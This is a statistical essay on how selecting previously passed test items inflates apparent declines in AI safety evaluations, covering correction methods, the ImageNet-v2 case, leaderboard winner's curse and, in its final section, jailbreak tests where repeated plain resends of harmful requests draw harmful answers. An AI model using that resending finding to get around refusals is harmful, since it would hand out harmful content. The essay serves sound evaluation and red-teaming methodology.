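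The evaluator should write down the selection rule, the number of repeats and the main comparison before the first run. Otherwise they can easily try several filters and report the one with the largest decline. Huang and Zhang disclose that they chose their main tests after a first analysis of the data. In one of those tests, the models most swayed by a user's opposing opinion were not the ones most swayed by a plain objection. They checked this finding on 80 new scenarios with reworded lines, and it held up.

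## Correcting results already collected on selected items

When an evaluator has already filtered a test, the best remedy is to rerun the old model as a control. But the old model may be gone, and someone reading another group's report usually can't rerun anything. Anyone without a control run has to estimate the false decline from whatever records survive.

The bias is easiest to correct when the evaluator ran every item under both conditions and dropped the first-run failures afterwards. Putting those items back removes the bias. Correction is harder when the evaluator ran only the kept items under the new condition.

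### Several baseline runs

An evaluator who has two baseline runs of the full set can use one to choose the items and the other to supply their baseline score. Luck in the first run then affects which items are chosen but not their baseline score. Statisticians call this split-sample estimation, or cross-fitting when the two runs swap roles.

In the running example, this gives the same 4.75-point decline as a control re-run. The evaluator then swaps the runs, choosing items by the second and taking the baseline from the first, and averages the two estimates.

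If the model has not changed, averaging the two estimates lowers the variance by a quarter. It would lower it by half if the estimates were independent, but they share most of their data. The swap also needs new results for every item that passed either run, which is about 945 items in the example. An evaluator who tested only the 900 that passed the first run can compute only one of the two estimates.

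If the evaluator kept only items that passed all five baseline runs, no run is left to supply a baseline, because every run helped choose the items. The evaluator can instead go back to the full set, find the items that passed the first four runs, and count how many of them failed the fifth. The expected false decline after four passes is never smaller than the one after five, so subtracting it gives a cautious estimate of the real decline. In the running example, the expected false decline is 2.0 points after four passes and 1.7 after five.

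### One baseline run and an outside estimate of ρ

A single baseline run of the full set gives μ but not ρ. The evaluator can take ρ from another source, such as a repeated run of a similar test on the same model, and subtract (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) from the measured drop. In the running example, the measured drop is 9.75 points and μ is 0.9.

| Assumed ρ | False decline | Real decline that remains |
|---|---|---|
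| 0.3 | 7 points | 2.75 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 4.75 points |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 7.75 points |

The corrected decline nearly triples between the first row and the last, so a single figure based on a borrowed ρ would look more precise than it is. The evaluator should report the corrected decline for a range of plausible ρ values. It is easier to tell whether there was a decline than how large it was. The kept items' score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the corrected decline exceeds two standard errors for any ρ above about 0.23.

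An error in ρ matters less when the model passes nearly every item. An error of 0.1 shifts the corrected decline by 4 percentage points when μ is 0.6, by 1 point when μ is 0.9, and by 0.1 points when μ is 0.99.

Subtraction corrects the average but cannot identify which failures were due to chance. If the new condition is a different model, subtraction also doesn't remove the part of the drop that comes from the old model's particular strengths.

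### Pass counts for each item

If the evaluator recorded how many times each item passed in k baseline runs, a beta distribution gives a corrected score for every item. The evaluator first estimates μ and ρ from the full set, including the items that the filter later removed, and calculates

a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ

In the running example, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. The best estimate of the pass probability of an item that passed x times in k runs is then

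(a + x) / (a + b + k)

Suppose a model refused a harmful request in all five baseline runs and in four of five runs under an attack. The raw scores are 100 and 80 percent, a drop of 20 points. The corrected baseline is (0.9 + 5)/(1 + 5), or 98.3 percent, so the estimated drop is 18.3 points. If the model had passed a single baseline run instead, the corrected baseline would be 1.9/2, or 95 percent. This equals the retest rate from the earlier formula, so this method and the subtraction agree for a single run.

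Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves each score towards the overall average of 90 percent. An item that passed four times in five moves from 80 to 81.7 percent, and one that never passed moves from zero to 15 percent. Scores move less when there are more runs.

To correct a filtered test, the evaluator averages the shrunken baseline scores of the kept items and subtracts their average raw score under the new condition. The new scores should not be shrunk, because they were not used to choose the items.

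The method assumes a beta distribution, which can fit badly when most items always pass or always fail and the rest form a separate group. For the collection of 80 two-headed coins and 20 fair ones, a beta distribution with the same μ and ρ predicts a false decline of 2.0 points after five heads in a row, but the actual decline is 0.4 points. The error can be larger for an individual coin. A coin that landed heads four times in five must be fair, so its chance of heads is 50 percent, but the formula gives 82 percent.

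Comparing the observed pass counts with those the fitted distribution predicts can reveal the problem. For five tosses of the 100 coins, the beta distribution predicts about nine coins with exactly four heads, when we should expect about three. The check is informative only if there are enough borderline items. Llama 3.1 8B had mixed results on only one of Chen and colleagues' function-calling tasks, which is too few to judge the shape of a distribution.

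Shrinking every item towards the same average is another weakness if the test mixes different kinds of request. Larsen found much steadier labels on self-harm prompts than on copyright requests, so a self-harm prompt should shrink towards the self-harm average.

Auerbach and colleagues corrected for a similar problem in New York City's road safety programme. Pedestrian deaths at the locations the city had prioritized fell by 27 percent, from an average of 99 a year to 72, while deaths elsewhere rose by 20 percent. They replaced the earlier death counts with the counts expected on such roads. A method that assumed no particular distribution but ignored differences between roads overcorrected. With a model that included road characteristics, about two-thirds of the original decline remained.

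### Only the passed items and one run

Reports often give only the number of kept items and the number that failed under the new condition. No calculation from these two counts can separate a false decline from a real one, because the same failures could come from a noisy test of an unchanged model or a perfectly repeatable test of a worse one. Auerbach and colleagues make this point about roads, where judging how much of a fall is an artefact requires knowing the population of roads the city chose from.

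If the report also gives the original pass rate, the upper limit of 1 − μ on the drop due to chance still applies. In the running example, this limit is 10 points, so chance could explain the whole measured drop of 9.75 points. The limit is more useful for models that pass nearly everything. If μ had been 0.98, at least 7.75 of the 9.75 points would have been real, apart from sampling error.

### Formulas from medicine

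Medical trials often enrol patients because their readings are high, as the blood pressure clinic does in Senn's simulation. The statistician Martin Bland describes a trial of borage oil for eczema in which the average symptom score fell whether or not patients received the active treatment.

Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, sets out the standard formula for readings that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If a clinic enrols everyone above a cutoff, the expected fall without treatment is

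C × σ × (1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the first readings and ρ is the correlation between the first and second. C is the number of standard deviations by which the enrolled group's average exceeds the population average. It depends only on the cutoff and is about 1.4 for the top fifth of patients. In Linden's simulation, medical costs averaged $5,000 with a standard deviation of $1,350. With a ρ of 0.5, the costs of the most expensive fifth fell by about $945 with no treatment.

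C × σ is the distance between the selected group's first average and the overall average. If a pass-or-fail filter replaces the clinic, every selected item has a first score of 1, so the distance is 1 − μ and the formula becomes (1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

The pass-or-fail version does not need a normal distribution. The medical formula assumes that the expected second reading rises in a straight line with the first. When the first reading is a single pass-or-fail run, a straight line always fits, because the run has only two possible scores and a line can join any two points.

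The assumption can fail when scores take many values. Linden tried the formula on a physical health survey of 118 people who had received no intervention and whose scores were far from normally distributed. The 34 lowest scorers rose by an average of 8.3 points in three months, but the formula predicted only 3.4. Average pass rates over several runs are often far from normal too, with most items near 0 or 1, so an evaluator should not apply the formula with C to them. The beta method is usually a better choice.

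Medical researchers also use baseline-adjusted regression, or analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). It predicts each patient's final score from both the treatment group and the baseline score, so it compares patients who started at the same level. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* illustrates the benefit with an imaginary trial in which acupuncture does nothing and low scores are bad. If the acupuncture group happens to start lower than the control group, comparing final scores makes acupuncture look harmful, because some of the gap remains. Comparing changes makes it look helpful, because the group that started lower rises more. ANCOVA adjusts for the starting gap.

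Adjusting for baseline scores cannot correct the results of a test filtered on a single run. Every kept item has the same baseline score, so there is nothing to adjust for, and there is no control group. Adjustment could help if the items had several baseline runs and the evaluator had randomly assigned each item to the old or the new condition. A logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a pass, would then suit the data better than a linear regression.

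Medical researchers also often leave regression to the mean uncorrected. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* (Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 observational studies of body weight, blood pressure and related measures. About half used only models that adjusted for the baseline, 44 percent used only models that did not, and few gave a statistical reason for their choice. Only two explicitly tried to address regression to the mean. The review excluded studies with purely yes-or-no outcomes, so its advice does not transfer directly to refusals.

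### Picking the items that got worse

All the filters so far use only baseline results. An evaluator might instead look for the items with the largest measured drops, which depend on results from both conditions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) did this for correct answers in *The Illusion of Robustness* and estimated the resulting bias in two ways. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, irrelevant context changed many individual scores but barely affected the averages.

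They gave eight models up to 500 questions from each of four tests of knowledge and reasoning. In one condition, about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words came before the question. At temperature 1.0, each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it (twice for each of ten different texts).

Zhang and colleagues report two main measures. Instability is the average absolute change in a question's score. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

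Both measures are above zero even for an unchanged model. If a model answers a question correctly 15 times in 20 and then 14 times in 20, the drop counts as 5 points of instability. A rise from 14 to 15 also counts as 5 points, so chance rises and falls cannot cancel out.

Chance has a stronger effect on the questions with the largest drops. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, the difference in its score between two sets of 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. In a test of 500 such questions, the 50 with the largest drops would fall by about 28 points on average even if the model had not changed, because by chance it did well on them in the first set and badly in the second. Real tests have fewer borderline questions, so the effect is smaller, but even 20 answers per condition do not eliminate it.

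To estimate the effect, Zhang and colleagues simulated experiments in which the extra text did nothing. For each question, they made a mock baseline and ten mock contexts by drawing at random, with replacement, from the 20 answers the model had given without extra text. They calculated both measures on the mock data, repeated this 1,000 times, and called the averages the noise floor. Their main results are the observed values minus this floor.

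They also checked the worst-tail results with split samples. They randomly divided the answers to each question into two halves, used one half to find the worst tenth of the questions, and used the other half to measure the drop on those questions. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random divisions. The table gives results for five of the 32 combinations of model and test, in percentage points.

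| Model and test | Change in average score | Observed worst-tail drop | Noise floor | After subtraction | Split-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 16.9 | 12.6 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA | −0.2 | 26.1 | 18.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 61.7 |

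The floor accounts for three-quarters of the observed drop for GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, but less than a fifth for Mistral Large 3, whose corrected drop of 53.2 points is the largest in the study. The highest corrected instability was 13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA. Its average score rose by 8.5 points with the meaningless text, while its worst tenth fell by 21.5.

Zhang and colleagues call their subtraction a noise-floor correction and say it does not give an unbiased estimate of the text's effect. One reason is that luck alone determines which questions fall in the worst tenth in the simulated experiments. In the real data, many questions in the worst tenth have large true drops, so bad luck contributes less to their measured drops. Subtracting the whole floor therefore tends to remove too much.

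Their results fit this explanation, since the split-sample estimate is higher than the subtracted one in 31 of the 32 combinations. The split-sample estimate is more likely to understate than overstate the drop in the true worst tenth, because a ranking based on half the answers misses some of the questions with the largest true drops.

A filter on first-run passes avoids this problem because it does not use the new results to choose items. On average, the measured drop equals the false decline plus the real decline among the kept items. Subtracting a correct estimate of the false decline therefore gives the real decline on average, however large it is.

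Shared noise can also create a false explanation for why some items change. The questions GPT-5.4 answered least consistently without extra text seemed much more likely to change (correlation 0.66). When Zhang and colleagues measured inconsistency and change from separate answers, the correlation fell to 0.21. A safety evaluator who uses the same baseline runs to identify borderline items and measure their decline would overstate the connection in the same way.

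Many of the individual changes were nevertheless real. On MMLU-Pro, the changes measured from one half of the answers correlated with those from the other half at 0.73 on average. The changes were also specific to each model, since the average correlation between different models' changes was zero. The items that one model handles worse under a new condition are therefore a poor guide to which items another model will handle worse.

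### Picking the best model

Choosing a model for its high score causes the same bias, even on a full set of items. Suppose a developer trains ten equally safe versions and releases the one that scores highest on a safety test. Its score probably includes some good luck, so the next version is likely to look worse even if it is just as safe. Economists call this the winner's curse.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of luck on public leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score. One was SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems had tried to fix 500 real software faults. Luck here means the effect of which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The paper used one set of results per system, so its correction does not cover variation between runs.

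Their method is a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing at random from the existing data. For SWE-bench Verified, it draws a sample of 268 tasks with replacement from the 500 and finds the system with the highest score on that sample. It then subtracts that system's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. The estimated bias is the average difference over 5,000 such samples, scaled down to allow for their smaller size.

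The correction lowered the score of the two systems tied for first place from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. The leaderboard's top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the 500 tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. On average, the winner's first score was 1.96 points too high, and the correction reduced this error to 0.18 points. The correction worked less well further down the ranking. For second place, it turned an average overestimate of 0.66 points into an underestimate of 0.72.

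They also compared several corrections on simulated leaderboards, where they knew each model's true score. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which reflects both bias and random variation.

| Correction | Average error in the winner's score | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Bootstrap with all the tasks | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
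| Beta shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Sample splitting removed almost all the bias, but its corrections varied more from one simulated leaderboard to the next. Beta shrinkage, described above for items but applied here to models, removed only about 22 percent of it. Xu and colleagues note that their version ignores that all the models attempt the same tasks and assumes that model scores follow a beta distribution. Scores on the full leaderboard probably vary too widely for shrinkage towards a common average to have much effect on a close contest at the top.

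An evaluator choosing between models or prompts has to put different items in each part of the split, rather than different runs of the same items. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this to cases where developers try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. Its method repeatedly divides a separate pool of questions, uses one part to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results.

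Correcting a score is not always worthwhile, because the correction adds random error. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for experiments in which a company tests several options and adopts the best. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were about equally good. When one option was much better than the others, luck rarely decided the winner, and the uncorrected score was the best estimate.

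## A worked case from image classification: the ImageNet-v2 accuracy drop

In 2019, researchers built a new version of the ImageNet test set and found that every classifier they tried did much worse on it. A second group later traced most of the drop to the use of noisy measurements to select images. The noise came from the people who had checked the images, not from the classifiers, but the mistake is closely related to keeping only the test items a model passed when some of those passes were luck.

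ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". Researchers had compared classifiers on the same test images for years, so they might have tuned their methods to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building ImageNet-v2, a set of 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

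### Matching the new images to the old

Recht and colleagues took candidate images from the photo site Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources. They showed grids of 48 images to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who ticked the ones that contained an object of a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's acceptance rate, which Recht and colleagues call the selection frequency, is the share of those workers who ticked it.

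The grids also included some of the original test images, so the same workers rated both. For each class, Recht and colleagues picked ten candidates whose acceptance rates had the same distribution as the originals'. If 40 percent of the original goldfish images had rates between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. The average rate was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original, so the new images looked slightly easier, if anything.

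Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, with the best classifier dropping from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Overfitting to the old images was an unlikely cause, because it should have made the newest classifiers lose the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, perhaps because people had annotated them slightly differently.

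They also built two other sets from the same candidates, which showed how closely accuracy follows the acceptance rate.

| How the images were chosen | Average acceptance rate | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Rate of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest rates in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

This was puzzling because, if acceptance rates matter so much, models should have been about as accurate on a set with the same rates as on the original.

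### Why the matching failed

Engstrom and colleagues found that the matching was at fault. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would accept an image. If that share is 60 percent, at least eight of the ten will accept the image about one time in six.

An image's expected quality depends on its source as well as its rating. The original images had already passed ImageNet's quality filter. The Flickr candidates had not, and many were poor examples of their class. A candidate rated 0.75 is therefore quite likely to be a weaker image that was rated too high by chance, while an original with the same rating is more likely to be a better image that was rated too low. If new workers rated both images, the ratings would regress towards different means.

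Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that match pile A by landing heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,000 will do so. The original ten flips can't distinguish it from a coin in pile A, but ten more would reveal the difference.

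They also worked out the bias in a simple model. Suppose that the true acceptance rates of the candidates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and those of the original images follow one with parameters a + 1 and b, which has a higher average. After n workers rate each candidate, the researcher keeps it with a probability proportional to

(frequency of its rating among the originals) / (frequency of its rating among the candidates)

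If the ratings were exact, this ratio would be proportional to the true rate, s, and the kept images would have the same distribution as the originals. With n noisy ratings, of which k are acceptances, the ratio is proportional to (a + k)/(a + b + n). An image with true rate s gets ns acceptances on average, so its chance of being kept is proportional to a + ns. The ns part favours good images, as intended, but the a part is the same for every image and lets in candidates regardless of quality. The true rates in the new set then follow a mixture:

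new set = n/(n + a + b) × intended distribution + (a + b)/(n + a + b) × candidate pool

The weight on the intended distribution equals the reliability of an average of n ratings in the candidate pool, which the Spearman–Brown formula gives. With no ratings, the new set is a random sample of candidates. More ratings bring it closer to the original, but no finite number makes the two match.

For example, if a and b are both 2, the candidates have an average true rate of 0.5 and the originals 0.6. With ten workers, the weight is 10/14, so the new set's average true rate is 0.571, as though 29 percent of the set came straight from the candidate pool. But its average observed rate is 0.6, the same as the originals', so the matching appears to have worked. With 40 workers, the average true rate would be 0.591.

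### Measuring the rates again

Engstrom and colleagues then collected new ratings from 40 workers for each image. Each grid mixed ten original images, ten from ImageNet-v2, 22 other Flickr images and six controls from the wrong class, and workers could not tell which set an image came from. The average acceptance rate was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for ImageNet-v2, which is 4.5 points lower. In the first study, the ImageNet-v2 rate had been 2 points higher than the original images' rate, at 73 percent compared with 71.

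Both rates were higher than before, probably because the procedure had changed. Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more, accepted only those with a good record, and put more correct images in each grid. These changes should have affected both sets about equally, but that is an assumption, so the researchers also looked for the bias in the first study's own ratings.

They first added noise by using five ratings per image for the matching instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from about 12 points to 14. The gap was still shrinking as they went from nine ratings to ten, which suggests that more ratings would have reduced it further.

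Next, they split the ratings, using five to choose the images and the rest to measure them. The chosen images had an average rate of 0.71 on the ratings used to choose them, the same as the originals, but only 0.69 on the held-out ratings.

Finally, they changed the pool by dropping every candidate that fewer than two of four held-out workers had accepted, then matched the remaining candidates using five other ratings. If matching worked, the starting pool would make no difference. The resulting set had nearly the same average observed rate as one drawn from the full pool, but classifiers scored about 3 points higher on it.

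The held-out ratings showed a deficit of about 2 points, compared with 4.5 for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the size of this deficit is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. If half the workers had ticked nothing, for instance, the deficit would have halved, but the images would have been just as hard for the classifiers. Estimating the effect on accuracy required a further calculation, and the original ten ratings per image were too few for it.

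### Correcting the accuracy gap

The aim was to estimate how accurate the classifiers would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same true acceptance rates as the originals. The obvious method is to group the new images by their observed rate, measure accuracy in each group, and weight the groups by their shares of the original set. With 40 ratings per image, this cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7.

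But this reweighting also matches on noisy rates, so it repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in two ways.

The first method was the jackknife, a standard way to reduce bias. It leaves out one rating at a time, measures how much the answer changes on average with 39 ratings instead of 40, and multiplies that change by 39 to estimate the remaining bias. This assumes that the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n. The gap fell to 4.6 points, but a check of that assumption suggested that the correction was probably too small.

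The other method modelled the true rates directly, in three steps:

1. For each set, fit a distribution of true rates that would produce the observed ratings once the chance variation between workers is included. They used a mixture of three beta distributions, which is more flexible than a single one.
2. Fit a smooth curve for a classifier's accuracy on new images at each true rate, again allowing for noise in the ratings.
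3. Average this curve over the original set's distribution of true rates.

| Correction | Remaining accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting with 5 ratings per image | 8.5 points |
| Reweighting with 10 ratings | 7.3 points |
| Reweighting with 40 ratings | 5.7 points |
| Jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Beta mixture model | 3.6 points |

The final estimate is 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, so differences in acceptance rates account for about 8 of the original 11.7 points. The estimate barely changed with fewer ratings or more beta distributions. The two corrections rest on different assumptions and give similar answers, which makes the result more convincing than either correction would be alone.

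Some of the remaining 3.6 points could also be bias. The statistical model does not account for some workers ticking images more freely than others. Also, two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different ideas of what counts as a throne, had approved the original images, while only the later group had approved the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these effects from overfitting or from a real weakness in the classifiers.

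### Later work by the makers of ImageNet-v2 and others

The classifiers do get more of the ImageNet-v2 images wrong, and the correction doesn't change that. Recht and colleagues had already suspected that the images were harder, and the bias explains how they could be harder despite the matching. Researchers still disagree about whether a good classifier should do worse on them.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), a team that included all four creators of ImageNet-v2, compared people with classifiers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five trained people labeled 1,000 images from the original ImageNet validation set and 1,000 from ImageNet-v2, shuffled together. Any valid label counted as correct. Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than 1 point, but the classifiers still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNet-v2. The researchers concluded that the classifiers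 have a real weakness that people do not share.

This is good evidence that people can recognize the new images, but weaker evidence that the two sets are equally hard. The labellers had trained extensively and could take as long as they liked, so they could make up for a harder image by spending more time on it. Their median time was a minute or less on 756 of the original images and 714 of the new ones. That difference is barely larger than chance would explain, but its direction fits Engstrom and colleagues' account.

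Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), three of whom had helped make ImageNet-v2, cited the human results in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and continued to use the set as a test of robustness. They tested 204 classifiers and compared each one's accuracy on the new images with the accuracy expected from its score on the original set. A bias that makes the new images harder for every classifier largely cancels out of this comparison. Even so, few classifiers did better than expected, and in the best case the drop was 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

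Another explanation is that ImageNet gives each image only one correct label, so a classifier that answers "keyboard" for a picture labeled "desk" is marked wrong even if the picture shows both. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an estimate that 34.4 percent of ImageNet-v2 images have several valid labels, against 30.0 percent of the originals. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) puts the ImageNet-v2 share at about 48 percent. When Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues allowed 315 classifiers as many answers as each image had valid labels, the accuracy gap between the two sets shrank substantially.

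This may not account for the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues left unexplained. Workers may be less likely to accept a cluttered picture, so adding the contributions of the two explanations could count some points twice.

### What carries over to safety tests

The closest parallel in safety testing is replacing an old set of prompts, perhaps because they have leaked into training data. Suppose an evaluator generates thousands of candidate prompts, has a few people rate how clearly harmful each one is, and keeps those whose ratings match the old set's. If the candidates are milder on average, many of the kept prompts will be borderline requests that the raters happened to score as more harmful than they are. A model will refuse fewer of them, and the evaluator may conclude that the model had memorized the old prompts. Asking new people to rate both sets after the selection would show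 that the new prompts are milder.

A perfect first-run score on a set of passed items is like the ten heads in the coin example, so the evaluator needs a control re-run or held-out results.

The evaluator has to repeat the measurement that selected the items. Workers' ratings selected the images for ImageNet-v2, so running the classifiers again would not have revealed the selection error. In a filtered safety test, the model's own graded responses select the items, so the evaluator has to run the model again. The formula for the false decline on passed items applies directly to such a test. For ImageNet-v2, noisy ratings first changed which images were in the set, so estimating the effect on accuracy also required relating accuracy to acceptance rates.

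The two kinds of selection also affect comparisons between models differently. The workers' ratings did not depend on any classifier, so ImageNet-v2 was harder for every classifier and their ranking hardly changed. Taori and colleagues also tested classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of images that one classifier, a ResNet-50, had got wrong. Classifiers less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate classifiers, each extra percentage point on ordinary images came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A therefore exaggerated the differences between the better classifiers, and a safety test built from past failures can do the same.

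## Jailbreak tests with several attempts per request

Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again after a refusal. Many jailbreak tests therefore allow several attempts at each request and count the request as broken if any attempt gets a harmful answer. The attack success rate is then the share of requests broken, not the share of harmful responses. This is a sensible measure of what a persistent attacker could get. But if the evaluator first kept only the requests that the model refused once, each extra attempt gives a request it refuses only some of the time another chance to draw a harmful answer by chance alone.

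### How extra attempts enlarge the false decline

Let s be the probability that the model complies with a request on one attempt, so that s is 1 minus the pass probability. If attempts are independent, the model refuses N times in a row with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. Averaging over all the requests gives

success within N attempts = 1 − E[(1 − s)ᴺ]

For requests that the model has already refused once, the expected rate is

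1 − E[(1 − s)ᴺ⁺¹] / E[1 − s]

With one attempt per request, this is the false decline from the earlier sections. In the running example, s follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, and the model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests on the first run. The table shows the expected results when the evaluator resends those 900 requests without an attack.

| Plain attempts after the first refusal | Requests answered at least once | Share of the 900 |
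|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5% |
| 3 | about 94 | 10.5% |
| 10 | about 167 | 18.5% |
| 100 | about 310 | 34.5% |

A ten-attempt attack that succeeds on 18.5 percent of initially refused requests therefore does no better than plainly resending each request ten times. An evaluator who compared it with a single plain resend would overstate the attack's effect by 13.5 percentage points.

The ten-attempt figure can't be calculated from the 5 percent average alone. The formula 1 − 0.95¹⁰ assumes that every request has the same 5 percent chance of being answered, so its result, 40 percent, is too high. In the example, a minority of borderline requests account for most of the answers, and once the model has answered one of those requests, answering it again doesn't raise the figure.

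The mean and ρ no longer determine the size of the false decline either. With the 80 two-headed coins and 20 fair ones, the false decline is 5.6 points for one new toss, slightly more than in the beta example. For ten new tosses it is only 11.1 points, because only the ten fair coins that passed the filter can land tails.

The upper limit on the decline that chance could explain also rises with more attempts. It is 1 − μ for one attempt, where μ is the original refusal rate, and 1 − μᴺ for N attempts. The limit is reached when all requests have the same pass probability. If the model first refused 90 percent of requests, a ten-attempt attack without a control would have to break more than 65 percent of the kept requests before a reader could rule out that resending alone explains the result. If the model first refused 98 percent, the limit is 18 percent.

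A stricter filter helps only to a limited extent when a test allows several attempts per request. If the evaluator keeps only requests that the model refused in all five attempts, the false decline is 1.7 points for a single new attempt, but ten new attempts would still get an answer to about 10 percent of those requests.

### Matching the attempts and the judge

Evaluators should give the plain request as many attempts as the attack and grade both with the same judge, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends alongside the usual single-attempt baseline. For example, if an attack gets five attempts per request, the unchanged request should also get five. The attack's effect is the difference between the two success rates.

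Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why an unmatched comparison fails even with unlimited data. They imagine a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the figures would still measure different things. A best-of-ten success rate and a one-attempt success rate also measure different things.

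An evaluator has to decide what counts as an attempt. One attack in Nguyen and colleagues' study could draw up to 25 responses from the target model while searching, but submitted only five for final grading. A control with five plain attempts would be lenient, because the attack used the other responses to choose its five, and a control with 25 would be stricter. Reporting both shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. Neither count includes the attack's other computation, such as calls to helper models.

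Each plain attempt needs a new conversation and a new random seed. If the attack stops at its first success, the control can stop there too, which saves money without changing the share of requests broken. The evaluator then has to grade each response as it arrives, using the same judge that determines when the attack stops.

Some attacks change the wording on each attempt, so each attempt is also another chance to hit on a wording that happens to work. A second control with neutral rewordings, as in the earlier section on design, would separate the effect of chance wording from the effect of the attack itself.

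### What resending obtained

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. They also sent each plain request 100 times to one of the models, Llama 2 7B, at temperature 0.8, their software's default. Three judges graded the results: a check for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B following a written scoring guide.

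| Judge | Llama 2, one plain attempt | Llama 2, 100 plain attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |

On the first attempt, all three judges counted every request as refused, so a filter that keeps requests the model first refused would have kept all 50. With 100 attempts per request and no attack, Qwen3-30B counted half of the requests as broken. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42 percent, using a standard they call subjective.

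In the main test, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, none of the eight attacks broke more than 30 percent of the requests on Llama 2. One hundred plain resends broke 50 percent, but every attack had far fewer attempts. The lower rates therefore don't show that the attacks are useless, and they can't be compared with the 50 percent, or with one another, unless all the methods get the same number of attempts.

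In a follow-up on another model, Vicuna 7B, changing the number of attempts per request reversed the ranking of two attacks. DeepInception succeeded on 32 percent of requests with a single response to each, while an attack the paper calls rewriting succeeded on 64 percent with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66 percent and rewriting fell to 16 percent.

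The change to rewriting removed starting points as well as responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its fall came from the number of responses alone. DeepInception's rise is easier to interpret. If each response had the same 32 percent chance of breaking any request, five responses would have broken about 85 percent of the requests. They broke 66 percent, as one would expect if some requests were much easier to break than others. With 50 requests and one run of each set-up, this is only a rough indication.

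### Judge errors add up over attempts

If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of refusals as harmful, independently each time, then over 50 attempts it will mark at least one as harmful for 39.5 percent of requests, even if the model never complies. Nguyen and colleagues give this calculation as an illustration, not as a measured error rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, had already warned that attacks with many attempts benefit from the judge's false positives on every query. They recommend reporting such attacks separately from those that test a single finished prompt, and checking the apparent successes by hand.

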